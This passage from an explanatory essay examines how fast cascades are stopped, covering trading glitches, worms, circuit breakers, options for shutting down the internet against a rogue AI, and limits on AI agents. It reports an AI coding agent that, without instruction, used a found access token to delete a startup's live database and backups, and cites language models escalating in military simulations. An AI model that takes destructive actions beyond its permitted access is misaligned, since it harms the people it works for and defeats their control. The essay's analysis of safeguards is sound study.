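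Knight's technicians searched for the fault while the router was still trading. They suspected the new code and removed it from the seven servers where it was working correctly. This attempted repair spread the fault, because those servers then fell back on the old function and also began to send endless orders.

This makes Knight a fast fault rather than a cascade, although its trades did move prices that other people had to deal with. In 37 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of the trading while the price moved by more than 10%. When a fault trades at a steady rate, stopping it in half the time roughly halves the damage. If the damage from a cascade doubled every minute, stopping it just one minute sooner would halve the total, but by that stage the damage would also be growing far faster than Knight's losses ever did.

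After 9:30, Knight's staff were paying attention to the problem and could have disconnected the router from the market. But according to the SEC, Knight had no procedures for such an incident and needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Without that guidance, its technicians tried to understand the fault before acting.

### Is it enough to press stop?

People can see that something is wrong without following four million trades. They need to be fast enough to stop the whole cascade once, not to keep up with each link in it. Comparing human reactions with a machine's step time, as in the argument from speed, is therefore a mistake. This is why Code Red is a different problem from Slammer, although both worms' packets travelled at the same speed. People also need much less time to understand a cascade if they only have to stop it. The FAA, for example, stopped departures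 before it knew what was wrong with its network.

But people still have to decide that this is the moment to press stop, and a needless stop can be expensive. Someone who wants to keep the expected loss low should stop when

probability of serious harm > cost of stopping ÷ harm that stopping would prevent

If disconnecting the router for the morning had cost Knight $5 million (an invented figure), staff at 9:30 should have done it even if they thought there was only about a 1% chance of losing $460 million. Waiting to be sure was the wrong policy, but it is natural for an employee who will have to justify the $5 million and will get no credit for preventing a disaster.

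Firms can write down in advance when to stop their machines and authorise whoever is on duty to do it. The decision then takes seconds, but it still takes time to detect the problem, get that person's attention and carry out the command. If the rule requires no judgement, a computer could apply it faster.

Stopping a system can also do harm. Aircraft already in the air when the FAA gave its order still needed the network to land. In the flash crash, trading firms that stopped to protect themselves removed buyers the market needed. Whoever stops a cascade also needs control of the machines involved. Knight had a single router to disconnect, and OpenAI could stop its own test runs, but during the Slammer outbreak thousands of organisations each had to block the worm on their own networks.

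The objection holds where one organisation controls the system, can stop it safely and has minutes to act. It does not apply to a cascade that ends before the person on duty can notice it, or to one that has spread to machines belonging to many owners.

### Switching off the internet

The broadest way to stop a cascade would be to shut down the whole internet. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2025) considers whether the United States could do this at short notice to counter a dangerous AI that had spread around the world. He examines three methods.

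The quickest way to shut down the internet would be through the border gateway protocol, which networks use to share lists of the addresses they can reach. If all the largest backbone providers withdrew their announcements of these addresses at nearly the same time, almost the entire internet would become unreachable. Sending the commands would not take long, but someone would first need control of all these companies at once. Many are outside the United States, and there is no published list of them. Monitoring systems would also detect the withdrawals and might automatically reverse them.

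Another way is to shut down the root servers of the domain name system. Twelve organisations run them, nine with headquarters in the United States, and there are nearly 2,000 copies around the world. Other servers store the answers they have already received, so Vermeer expects most lookups would fail only after a day. A program that already had the numerical addresses it needed could carry on. Slammer, for example, would have spread just as fast because it never looked up an address.

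The remaining way to stop a cascade is to disconnect the equipment. By one count, networks meet at more than 1,500 exchange points. More than 600 undersea cables are in use or planned, and satellites and private lines also connect networks. Vermeer considers it physically impossible to disconnect them all quickly enough to help. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and the main groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic. That would hamper an AI that had to move large amounts of data, but a cascade that needs only a few small messages could continue over the remaining connections.

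A nuclear detonation in space could damage electronics over a wide area with an electromagnetic pulse, but this would not be a quick way to disable them worldwide. Vermeer estimates that a worldwide effect would probably take hundreds of detonations, with pauses of unknown length between them for the atmosphere to recover.

Even the slower cascades can grow a lot in a day. The rate at which the July agents joined the attack on Hugging Face doubled about every two hours, and twelve doublings in a day would increase it 4,000-fold. The domain name method could catch a cascade early only if it spread about as slowly as the first npm worm, which would have grown sixteen-fold in a day. Governments would also hesitate, because hospitals, payments and power companies depend on the network, and many of the people trying to coordinate the response would depend on it too.

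Vermeer does not analyse local measures, such as cutting power to a data centre or disconnecting one network from the rest. He notes that authorities would probably prefer them wherever they could identify specific targets. One operator can order such a measure without waiting for others, but it works only if the cascade has not yet spread beyond the part that the operator can cut off.

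## Automatic limits that slow or stop a cascade

The fourth premise of the argument from speed is that no automatic limit stops the cascade first. Automatic limits can act much sooner than people can. The number of machines infected with Slammer doubled every 5.9 seconds, so if a filter had taken effect one second after detection, that number would have grown by only 12% in the meantime. Some limits, such as rate limits and back-off, lengthen the step time. Others, such as separation and staged release, reduce the number of machines an effect can reach. Circuit breakers interrupt feedback loops, and deliberate delay gives detectors time to work.

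### Rate limits and back-off

Matthew Williamson of Hewlett-Packard designed a rate limit for worms in *Throttling Viruses* (2002). An ordinary computer mostly contacts machines it has contacted recently, while a worm contacts many new ones. Williamson's program lets messages to recent contacts through immediately but queues those to new machines and releases one per second. Users seldom notice the delay. A worm soon makes the queue very long, which is a clear sign of infection.

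If every machine had had this limit in 2003, each one infected by Slammer would have contacted one new address a second instead of about 4,000, and the worm's doubling time would have risen from 5.9 seconds to 6.6 hours. The same limit would have raised Code Red's doubling time from 23 minutes to more than four hours. Administrators could have dealt with either worm at that pace.

But a worm that searches at random can keep growing through the machines that lack the limit:

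new growth rate ≈ old growth rate × share of machines without the limit

Slammer would still have doubled every 12 seconds with the limit on half of all machines, and every ten minutes with the limit on 99%. Owners also have little reason to install the limit, because it restricts what their own machine sends and so mainly protects other people's machines.

A limit of one new contact per second is even less effective when every message affects a new machine. The number of affected machines can still double every second, reaching about a million from a single machine in twenty seconds. That is about forty times as long as the simulated flash worm needed, but still too little time for people to respond.

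Back-off, which Google's program lacked in June 2025, is a rate limit that a program applies to its own retries. The program waits longer after each failed attempt. The waits might grow from one second to two, four and eight, with a random amount added to each. Suppose 10,000 programs lose contact with a server that can handle 1,000 requests a second. If each retries every second, the server receives ten times what it can handle. Once the waits have grown to 16 seconds, it receives 625 requests a second and can start to recover.

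Longer waits between retries help less when new requests keep arriving. In the earlier retry example, with 700 new requests a second and up to four attempts at each, longer waits only postpone the attempts, and in a long outage the server still receives 2,800 a second. A cap on retries works better. If retries may add no more than 10% to the original requests, the server receives at most 770 a second, though some requests fail that would have succeeded on another attempt.

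### Separation and staged release

Separation divides a network into compartments. If a million machines sit in 100 sealed compartments, a cascade that starts in one can reach at most 10,000 of them. Real compartments leak, because their owners need to exchange data, and even a small leak can be enough:

further compartments affected = machines per compartment × outside machines that each one affects

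Suppose only one affected machine in a thousand passes the effect to a machine outside its own compartment. An effect that has spread through a compartment of 10,000 machines will then have entered about ten other compartments, and each of those will pass it on in the same way. If the compartments held 500 machines each, each affected compartment would pass the effect to an average of only 0.5 others, and the spread between compartments would die out.

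Staged release applies the same idea to an operator's own updates. Suppose an operator sends an update to 1% of its servers, to 10% after an hour and to all of them after two hours. A fault that appears within twenty minutes affects 1% of the servers, one that takes ninety minutes affects 10%, and one that takes more than two hours affects all of them. Operators do not know beforehand how long a fault will take to appear. Google released its faulty code region by region in 2025 and saw nothing wrong, because the code did not run until a new policy arrived, and that policy reached every region at once. Settings and data therefore need staged release as much as code does.

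Delaying an update is also risky when it repairs a security flaw. Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor, pointed out in her June 2026 speech that attackers can study a patch to find the flaw it repairs, then attack machines that haven't installed it. She wants fast patching across finance and the energy and telecoms networks it relies on. She also acknowledged that patching can cause disruption, as a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike did in 2024. Releasing updates in stages that last hours rather than weeks would reduce the risk of disruption without giving attackers much more time.

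### Holding suspicious traffic back

The fastest worms leave too little time even for automatic detectors. Staniford and colleagues considered in 2004 how a network could defend itself against a flash worm that spreads in half a second. A detector that looks for the same content in many places has to collect enough examples first, and by then the worm has already spread far. A decoy computer might recognise the worm at first contact, but it would have to warn the rest of the network effectively within a second. They concluded that detectors throughout the network would probably have to hold back suspicious traffic until they had enough evidence to judge it.

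Suppose the detectors need two seconds to combine their evidence. If they let suspicious messages through in the meantime, the worm has finished spreading before they reach a conclusion. If they hold each message for two seconds, the worm's first messages are still waiting when the conclusion comes. The average cost to ordinary traffic is

average added delay = share of messages held × holding time

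Holding 1% of messages for two seconds adds an average of 20 milliseconds per message, a quarter of the time a message takes to travel from Virginia to London and back. The held messages wait the full two seconds, which would ruin a phone call. But a false alarm only delays a message, so the detectors can act on much weaker evidence than they would need to block it permanently.

Some email filters already work this way, opening an attachment on an isolated machine before delivering it. Staniford and colleagues expected little from the defences of their time and thought the best hope was to keep lists of vulnerable machines away from attackers.

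### Circuit breakers in American markets

A market circuit breaker halts trading when prices have moved by a set amount. Programs in a selling spiral react to trades, so the spiral cannot continue during a halt, and slower buyers have time to arrive. The five-second pause that preceded the recovery in 2010 probably worked this way.

Under rules the SEC described in 2021, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 from the previous day's close halts all American share trading for 15 minutes, and a 13% fall halts it again. Each halt can happen only once a day, and neither applies from 3:25 p.m., 35 minutes before the close. A 20% fall ends trading for the day. The rules began as a trial in 2013, and the SEC made them permanent in 2022.

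Price bands, known as *limit up–limit down*, bar an exchange from carrying out a trade too far from a share's average price over the previous five minutes. The limit is 5% for the largest companies and 10% for most others, and it is wider at some times of day. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes. The bands can therefore prevent trades at a penny, like those of 2010, without closing the whole market.

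Thresholds produce false alarms, which do more harm the longer the halt lasts. If a short pause costs $10,000 and would prevent a loss of $100 million in a real cascade, it pays for itself if at least one alarm in 10,000 is real. Closing the market for the day requires much better evidence, so it makes sense to start with short pauses and save long ones for larger falls.

### The halts of 24 August 2015

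On 24 August 2015 the price bands halted trading far more often than intended. According to the SEC's *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015), the trouble began before the stock market opened at 9:30. The E-Mini, a future on the S&P 500, fell 5%, the most its exchange allowed before the open. A fund that tracks the same index had no such limit and fell further. Traders who could no longer sell the future at a lower price could still sell the fund, so the limit moved some of the selling there instead of stopping it.

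When the market opened, other safeguards delayed trading in many shares. Nearly half of the securities held by exchange-traded funds did not start trading on time on the New York Stock Exchange, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. Trading firms normally keep a fund's price close to the value of the shares it holds by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other, but they could not do this reliably without prices for the shares. Many funds dropped sharply, and the price bands then halted trading in them.

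Trading was halted 1,278 times that day, and 1,058 of those halts were in just 327 exchange-traded products. These products averaged more than three halts each, so for many of them a five-minute pause was not enough for the price to settle. The funds fell because one safeguard had removed the information that kept their prices steady, and a second safeguard then repeatedly interrupted trading in them.

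The delayed openings do not fully explain the price swings. A large fund that tracks Nasdaq shares also swung wildly, although all of those shares opened on time, and 80% of exchange-traded products had no halts. Some people in the industry wanted fewer halts, and InvestmentNews' *ETF scrutiny continues after chaos of Aug. 24* quotes one who argued that buyers and sellers would then have found the right prices more efficiently. That might be true of funds whose shares were trading normally, but the first trades in a fund with no reliable value could have been at absurd prices.

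### China's breaker of January 2016

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker on 4 January 2016. A 5% fall in the CSI 300 share index halted trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall closed the market for the day. Both happened on the first day, the second about seven minutes after trading resumed. On 7 January the index fell 5% within 15 minutes of opening. After the halt, the fall reached 7% in a minute or two, which closed the market before 10 a.m. The China Securities Regulatory Commission suspended the breaker that evening.

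The commission said that the breaker had a "magnet effect": as the index neared a threshold, some investors sold early because they feared they would soon be unable to sell, and their sales pushed the index to the threshold faster. A breaker that people expect to close the market can therefore raise the loop gain just before it interrupts the loop.

The evidence from these two days is suggestive but weak, because investors had other reasons to sell, including a falling currency and the approaching end of a ban on sales by large shareholders. The index fell about 5% again on 11 January, when no breaker was in force.

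The small gap between the thresholds probably made things worse, because after the first halt investors knew that a further fall of two percentage points would end trading for the day. The first market-wide halt in the United States, on 27 October 1997, had a similar problem. A federal Working Group reported that the Dow Jones index had fallen 350 points, or 4.5%, when trading stopped for thirty minutes. When trading resumed, prices fell quickly and soon passed the next threshold, at 550 points, less than three percentage points further down.

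### March 2020

The American circuit breaker did not act again until March 2020, when it halted trading four times as the coronavirus spread. According to the law firm Sidley, the S&P 500 fell 7% at or soon after the open on 9, 12 and 16 March, recovered slightly after each 15-minute halt and then closed even lower. On 18 March the halt came in the middle of the day, and the index closed down by more than 5%.

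The halts did not prevent large losses, but they had little chance of doing so. A breaker can stop sales that trigger more sales, but news of the pandemic was a shared cause that would have lowered prices even if no trader had reacted to anyone else's sales. None of the four days reached the second threshold of 13%, though 16 March came close with a fall of 12%. Under China's thresholds, the market would have closed early on at least three of the four days.

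Researchers disagree about whether the American breaker has a magnet effect. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) presents a model in which investors sell early because they cannot adjust their holdings during a halt. In the model, prices become more volatile as the threshold approaches, which makes a halt more likely. MIT Sloan reports that the team compared the model with E-Mini trades from 2013 to 2020, measuring the market's distance from the next threshold at each moment, and found that the data broadly agreed.

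A World Federation of Exchanges press release, *New Research Finds Circuit Breakers Effective as Tools to Manage Volatility*, announced a more favourable study of the March halts. According to Global Trading, the study found that trading conditions generally improved after a halt and that traders held back from aggressive trading just before one, the opposite of a magnet effect. The federation has an interest in the result because it represents exchanges, which run the halts. Comparing conditions before and after a halt also cannot show how they would have changed without one.

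The exchanges' official review, *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), judged that the breaker had worked as intended. *Market-wide circuit breakers*, a position paper by the trading firm Optiver, agrees but criticises the lack of coordinated halts between the futures and share markets outside regular hours. Futures can get stuck at their 5% limit overnight, as they did in August 2015 and March 2020, which delays the remaining selling until the market opens. Optiver proposes extending the coordination to those hours and letting futures trade again after a pause.

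### Removing the reward for speed

A trading firm that slows down its own programs loses business to firms that don't, so an exchange or regulator usually has to impose a delay on everyone. Budish, Cramton and Shim proposed one way to do this in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015). In a *frequent batch auction*, the exchange collects orders for a short time, such as a tenth of a second, and then matches them all at a single price.

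They found that the E-Mini and a fund tracking the same index often had slightly different prices for a moment, which gave the fastest trader a safe profit. Between 2005 and 2011 the typical length of these moments fell from 97 milliseconds to 7, but the profit from each stayed about the same. Firms had spent heavily on speed without competing the profit away. In a batch auction, a slightly faster firm has an advantage only if news arrives just before the auction closes:

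chance that the faster firm benefits = its head start ÷ time between auctions

With a head start of 0.1 milliseconds and an auction every 100 milliseconds, the chance is 0.1%.

Batch auctions would also slow feedback. With ten auctions a second, a loop can complete at most ten passes in that time, so a gain of 1.2 per pass multiplies a disturbance about sixfold. If each pass took ten milliseconds, the same gain would multiply it about eighty million times in a second. Sixfold growth per second is still far too fast for people to react to, so the auctions would need a circuit breaker as well. Collecting orders from buyers and sellers before setting a price might also lower the gain.

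American stock exchanges have not replaced continuous trading with these auctions. Taiwan's exchange used batch auctions for years but switched to continuous trading in March 2020. One American exchange, IEX, delays incoming orders by 350 microseconds, mostly by sending them through a 38-mile coil of fibre. The delay reduces some of the advantages of speed but is too short for a person to act.

### Safeguards that feed the cascade

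Whether a safeguard helps depends on whether it removes something the rest of the system needs. Three safeguards made matters worse in this way. The trading firms' automatic stops in 2010 removed buyers, the disconnections of Iberian power plants removed voltage control, and Microsoft's redirection of traffic used up spare capacity.

Designers can work out what happens if many copies of a safeguard act at once. A power plant protects its own equipment by disconnecting when the voltage rises too high, but if a hundred plants disconnect at the same voltage, they may bring down the grid. European grid rules therefore require many generators to stay connected through short disturbances. Giving each device a slightly different threshold or delay also helps, because they then disconnect gradually, and those still connected may have time to restore the balance. Both measures expose some equipment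 to more strain.

### Limits on AI agents

The framework Reid and colleagues wrote for the Australian government, published in August 2026, divides agents into three tiers by the minimum rules that bind them.

| Tier | Who governs the agents | Automatic limits within reach | What remains out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | One organisation governs them all | Caps on agents and resources; expiry times; shutdown of every sub-agent | Agents that customers or suppliers connect from outside |
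| Federated governance | Several organisations, under shared rules | Quotas on shared resources; waiting periods; circuit breakers for all participants | The inner workings of other organisations' agents; deals already completed with them |
| Open environments | Nobody governs them all | Limits on one's own agents | Halting other people's agents or revoking their credentials |

The fourth premise can easily be false in the first tier, because one organisation can install whatever limits it likes. It is closest to true in open environments, where an organisation can restrain its own agents but cannot stop a cascade among everyone else's agents.

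A quota on each agent does not limit their combined activity if agents can start others. Suppose each agent may take 100 actions a minute and starts two more agents. After ten rounds there are 2,047 agents, which together may take more than 200,000 actions a minute. A cap on the total number of sub-agents, which Reid and colleagues recommend, would limit this total. They also recommend that stopping an agent stop every agent below it, and that agents expire after a set time in case the stop signal fails.

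Revoking a credential works only if something checks the credential again. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a company authorises an agent to spend $20,000, then lowers the limit to $10,000 in the middle of a negotiation. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new one. Reid and colleagues want a check at every step that requires permission. In open environments there is no reliable way to tell everyone that a credential has been revoked, so current systems make credentials expire quickly. If they last an hour, the hypothetical group of agents whose numbers double every ten seconds could spread an effect to a million members long before the first credential expired.

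The framework proposes mandatory delays between a decision and the transaction for agents that deal with other organisations. A one-minute delay at each step would lengthen that group's 35 steps from 3.5 minutes to about 39. People could intervene in that time if something alerted them.

Another proposal limits agents to the speed at which people can review their actions. An organisation limits the approval queue to what its reviewers can handle, and if the queue exceeds that limit, the system has to slow down, pause less important agents or bring in more reviewers. If each review takes thirty seconds, ten reviewers can approve 1,200 actions an hour, and the agents may not exceed that rate. Agents that could do ten times as much work would be idle for most of the day. Reid and colleagues suggest letting automated rules approve low-risk actions that are easy to reverse, so that reviewers have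 more time for the others.

Logs can shorten the time people need to find the source of a cascade, though they do not slow it. When agents belong to several organisations, each organisation holds only its own part of the record. Reid and colleagues propose a shared log that links every agent's actions to an accountable owner and that no participant can alter unnoticed.

Using different models is a form of separation, but it gives less protection than one might expect. Reid and colleagues cite a comparison of more than 350 language models in which, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. They also describe a 2025 experiment in which agents from several companies spent four days looking for a contact list that one of them had made up.

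Reid and colleagues also propose circuit breakers for whole populations of agents. Where a breaker protects a shared resource, they would keep its thresholds secret so that agents cannot adapt to them. Secrecy would also make a magnet effect less likely, but it would make it harder for honest participants to plan for a halt. Voluntary restraint is not enough, because an organisation whose agents hold back loses out to competitors whose agents do not, so the shared rules have to enforce the limits.

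According to the framework, "no single operator can halt the cascade alone" in open environments. A common halt could be modeled on market circuit breakers, the withdrawal of faulty software from registries, or joint responses to cyberattacks. But nobody has brought the operators together to agree on one, and it is unclear whether the law would protect an operator that triggered a halt from claims over the interruption.

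### What is in force and what is only proposed

Individual companies set most of the limits now in force on AI agents. Model providers restrict how many tokens a customer can use per minute, though mainly to share out computing capacity. Some payment systems can now identify agents. In January 2026, Mastercard introduced a service in Australia that lets the shop and both banks recognise that an agent made a purchase. AIUC-1, a voluntary standard for AI agents, requires logs of their actions. The waiting periods and population-wide circuit breakers in the Australian framework are suggestions, and the government has not committed to acting on Reid and colleagues' work.

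The market circuit breakers already apply to trades made by AI agents, because they respond to prices regardless of who is trading. Breeden asked in her speech whether this is enough. She warned that agents responding in similar ways to the same triggers could amplify volatility when markets are under stress, especially if their goals drift from the original ones. She raised the possibility of guardrails, such as circuit breakers or kill switches, that would limit or stop trading across a market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown.

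Breeden said that trading firms currently use autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research, but that this could change quickly. The Bank of England is working with Germany's central bank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements to simulate how an agent's design affects herding. Reuters reported in April that the Bank of England rejected a parliamentary committee's description of its approach as "wait-and-see". Seers called the June speech a potential shift, after years in which the Bank had insisted that existing rules were sufficient. But The Next Web's *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns* (2026) notes that she proposed no specific rules.

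A market-wide switch also works only where someone can halt the whole market. In remarks on the same panel, *Artificial intelligence and Financial Stability*, Adrian (2026) warned that fast automated trading could spread from shares and currencies to private and fragmented markets, where circuit breakers and kill switches may be less effective. Cryptocurrency trading already has this problem. The forced sales of October 2025 took place on many separate exchanges, and no common breaker could have halted them all.

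## When a fast cascade does lasting harm

A cascade can spread too fast for people or automatic limits to stop and still do no lasting harm, if somebody can undo its effects. The fifth premise of the argument from speed is that nobody can undo them. A cascade's speed is a poor guide to whether this premise holds. Code Red reached about 359,000 servers in 2001, but restarting a server removed it. The Witty worm of March 2004 reached only about 12,000 machines, in roughly 45 minutes, but it overwrote random parts of their disks as it spread.

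The harm from a cascade can also come later than its spread. Code Red carried instructions to flood the White House website with traffic from 20 July 2001, the day after its main outbreak. Administrators moved the site to another address and the flood missed it, which prevented that part of the harm without stopping the worm.

Suppose that each machine suffers harm a time D after the effect reaches it. If people can call off the harm within D of the start, no machine suffers any, even if the cascade has already reached them all. If people take longer but the cascade is still growing, with a doubling time d, then at the moment they act

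share of affected machines already harmed = 2^(−D ÷ d)

In the invented group of agents, the number affected doubles every 10.3 seconds. If each agent were harmed one minute after being affected, less than 2% of the affected agents would have been harmed at any moment while the cascade was growing. At Code Red's doubling time of 23 minutes, the share would be 97%. But the cascade in the invented group would reach all million agents in about 3.5 minutes, and a minute later all of them would have been harmed. An administrator who needs twenty minutes to respond would be too late to save any of them, but could save them all if the delay were an hour.

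### What people can undo

| Effect | How people undo it | What they cannot get back |
|---|---|---|
| Moved prices, bad trades, faulty settings | Buyers return, exchanges cancel trades, operators restore the old settings | Losses on trades that stand |
| Deleted data, lost service | Staff restore backups and restart systems | The hours without service, and changes made since the last backup |
| Destroyed equipment | Owners buy and install replacements | The months or years of waiting |
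| Deaths, published secrets, weapons fired | They cannot | Everything |

Most of the measured cascades belong in the first two rows. Share prices recovered within minutes in 2010, although someone who had sold at half the earlier price still lost money. But one event can have effects in several rows. Spain and Portugal had electricity again within a day of the 2025 blackout, but fumes from a generator used during the outage killed three members of a family in Galicia.

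Which row a case belongs in also depends on preparation. The owner of a deleted database can restore it within hours from a good backup, but without one the loss is permanent.

### Agents that delete live data

In April 2026 an AI agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. The agent ran in the programming tool Cursor and used Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. Jacobs reports in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* that a single command to the hosting company Railway deleted the database and its backups in nine seconds.

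Abdelwahab gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Nobody had told the agent to delete anything, but it treated deletion as a reasonable step towards fixing an unrelated problem. It found an access token on the user's computer that gave access to the whole account. Anyone who deleted the same data through Railway's web dashboard had 48 hours to undo the deletion, but the programming interface that the agent used deleted it immediately.

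Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reports that Railway restored the data, apparently in full. The off-site copies Railway keeps in case of disaster probably made this possible. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) still lists significant data loss, but an AI wrote that summary, and it leaves out the recovery. It also lists a 30-hour outage, 12,000 times as long as the 9-second deletion.

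The case involved only one agent, but if an instruction to delete spread among agents with similar access, each could do as much harm in seconds.

Whether such a deletion is final can depend on the hosting company. Earlier in April, another Railway customer had asked the company to restore a lost database. An employee replied in *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, that the same command deletes data immediately and permanently. Abdelwahab writes that Railway keeps its off-site copies whether or not a customer has set up backups, so the employee's answer may have reflected company policy as much as technical limits.

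Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to its programming interface. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) explains that an overeager agent can no longer wipe out data "in a single round-trip". If a cascade now sent the delete command from thousands of accounts, the account owners would have two days to reverse the deletions, unless the agents could also cancel the delay.

Backups don't always restore everything. Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* that an agent running Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one, and that backups restored only part of the data. If a company backs up its data once a day, a deletion at a random moment destroys half a day's changes on average, and a faster response cannot bring them back. The deletion also leaves little time to respond. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds*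 describes a case in which an agent allegedly removed about 466 files a second.

### Stocks, batteries and travel time

Physical stocks usually slow a cascade down. If the pumps that fill a water tower stop, the taps keep running until the tower is empty:

time until the shortage = stock ÷ (rate of use − rate of supply)

A shop with three days' stock lasts three days without deliveries, or six if deliveries fall by half. When several links in a supply chain have reserves, the delays add up. Suppose the power fails and a phone mast keeps working for four hours on its battery. A depot that relies on the mast can then work from existing orders for another day, and the shops it supplies have three days' stock. Even if the failure crossed the power grid in seconds, the shelves would take more than four days to empty.

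*SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, August 2026), a review of AI in critical infrastructure, draws a similar contrast. Failures that pass between physical systems spread over hours and leave operators time to respond, while failures that pass through AI systems may spread at the speed of automation. The contrast is reasonable for failures that move from one service to another, but physical failures within a single service can be just as fast, as when the Iberian grid collapsed in 27 seconds.

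Thapa and colleagues call the evidence on AI-driven spread between systems "sparse". Of the 226 sources they kept, 157 dealt with new capabilities for attack and defence, and only 23 dealt with spread between systems. They treat the faster pace as plausible but not established.

They also give an invented example in which an attacker alters a document that an electricity company's AI assistant consults. The assistant then recommends a switching action that looks routine but is unsafe, an operator under time pressure accepts it, and other tools reuse the same wrong information. Stocks of fuel or spare parts would not delay the switching, because the bad advice affects the controls directly. But the operator still has to approve the action, so this failure would start at human speed.

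Buffers fail in other ways too. A power grid has little to draw on because it stores very little energy between the generator and the customer. Orders can also move faster than goods. If purchasing agents read about a coming shortage and each orders a month's supply, they can claim all the warehouse stock within minutes while production is still normal. If thousands of phone masts have the same type of battery, they may all stop working within the same hour.

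Manual operation is often the last safeguard. In December 2015 attackers remotely opened circuit breakers at Ukrainian substations and cut off power to about 225,000 customers. Staff drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand, and most customers had power again within about six hours. The attackers had also overwritten the software in devices that linked the substations to the control rooms, so operators had to run parts of the network by hand for months. Manual operation worked because the staff still knew how to do it and the breakers still had manual controls. As Bainbridge warned, operators lose such skills when automation takes over the routine work.

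Repair crews limit how quickly people can recover:

days to repair everything = damaged sites × days of work per site ÷ number of crews

Suppose 1,000 sites fail, each takes one crew a day to repair, and there are 50 crews. If the failures are spread over a year, there are fewer than three a day and the crews keep up. If all 1,000 sites fail within a minute, the last customers wait 20 days. A hospital with three days' fuel for its generator cannot wait that long. A cascade can therefore cause deaths because it is fast, even when people know how to repair the damage.

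### Could automated forces start a "flash war"?

Weapons do harm that nobody can undo. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries, which worked largely automatically, shot down a British and an American jet and killed three airmen. Those errors did not spread. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who works at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research organisation, worries about errors that would. In Foreign Policy (2018) and in a later interview with 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice, he compares a possible "flash war" to a flash crash. Set out in full, the argument has four premises:

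1. Competition pushes armed forces to automate, because the slower side loses.
2. Opposing automated forces react to each other, and their reactions escalate.
3. This happens before commanders understand it.
4. No common referee can halt both sides.

*War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) notes that many drones and other weapons already have fully automated engagement modes. According to the interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, Scharre does not think armed forces necessarily want to take people out of these decisions, but he expects competition to push them into it.

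Whether the reactions escalate depends on what the machines do. A ship's gun that shoots down an incoming missile dampens the exchange, because it removes a missile without attacking anyone. A battery that fires back at the launcher may amplify the exchange. The loop gain here is the average number of strikes that each strike provokes. Nobody knows this number for real armed forces, and commanders can change it by changing what their weapons are allowed to fire at.

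Commanders would probably struggle to understand such an exchange while it was happening. American regulators took almost five months to publish their reconstruction of the 2010 flash crash, even with complete trading records from both sides. Opposing commanders would have only their own records, and some of what they believed about the enemy would be wrong.

A fast cascade is worse in the military case than in the financial one because opposing forces share no system that could halt them both. The Chicago exchange could pause trading for five seconds because every E-Mini order went through its computers. Scharre points out that battlefields have no such fail-safe. People could use a hotline or a ceasefire, but both take time.

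#### Evidence from games

Wong and colleagues at RAND tested some of this in a wargame for *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). Players acted out a fictional future crisis in East Asia involving the United States, Japan and China, whose forces made wide use of AI and autonomous systems. The players could set how autonomously their systems acted, and they used these settings to show resolve. The systems' speed then led to escalation the players had not intended. Wong and colleagues also concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals meant to calm a crisis.

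A game like this can reveal a mechanism that planners had overlooked, such as players giving up control to look determined. It cannot show how likely that mechanism is, because this was a single exploratory game and the outcome of any such game depends partly on how its designers expect machines to behave.

Later experiments have used real language models. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues let language models run eight simulated nations. All five models escalated to some extent, in rare cases as far as using nuclear weapons. But each turn stood for a whole day, so the experiment tested the models' tendency to escalate, not whether speed takes control away from people. Those models are also several generations old.

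#### Flight times and human decisions

Weapons take time to arrive, which is one reason to doubt the comparison with markets. Suppose commanders need ten minutes to decide on a reply, and a program needs one second. If the weapon flies for thirty minutes, as a missile between continents does, automation cuts the total time to decide and strike from forty minutes to thirty. If it flies for ten seconds, automation cuts the total from about ten minutes to eleven seconds. A flash war is therefore most plausible in short-range fighting, and in jamming and cyberattacks, where the effect is almost immediate.

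Flight time gives less protection once the weapons are in the air, because neither side can call back a ballistic missile. Two automated forces could launch hundreds of missiles within seconds of a false alarm. Flight time can also set a deadline, because a government that expects to lose its own missiles on the ground has to decide whether to launch them before the enemy's arrive, even if the warning might be false.

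States can also reserve the gravest decisions for people. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Taking a few minutes to think is a relatively small disadvantage when a missile takes half an hour to arrive, but a much larger one in a drone fight that lasts seconds. Rodriguez quotes Bob Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, who asked how the United States would respond to competitors whose machines made faster but worse decisions.

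People can control the final decision without controlling the events that lead up to it. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that escalation can emerge from automated systems, human choices and incomplete information acting together, even if no AI decides to start a war. A president might keep sole control of nuclear weapons and still face a choice created by drones that had fought for a minute before anybody told him.

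### What a civilisation-scale cascade would need

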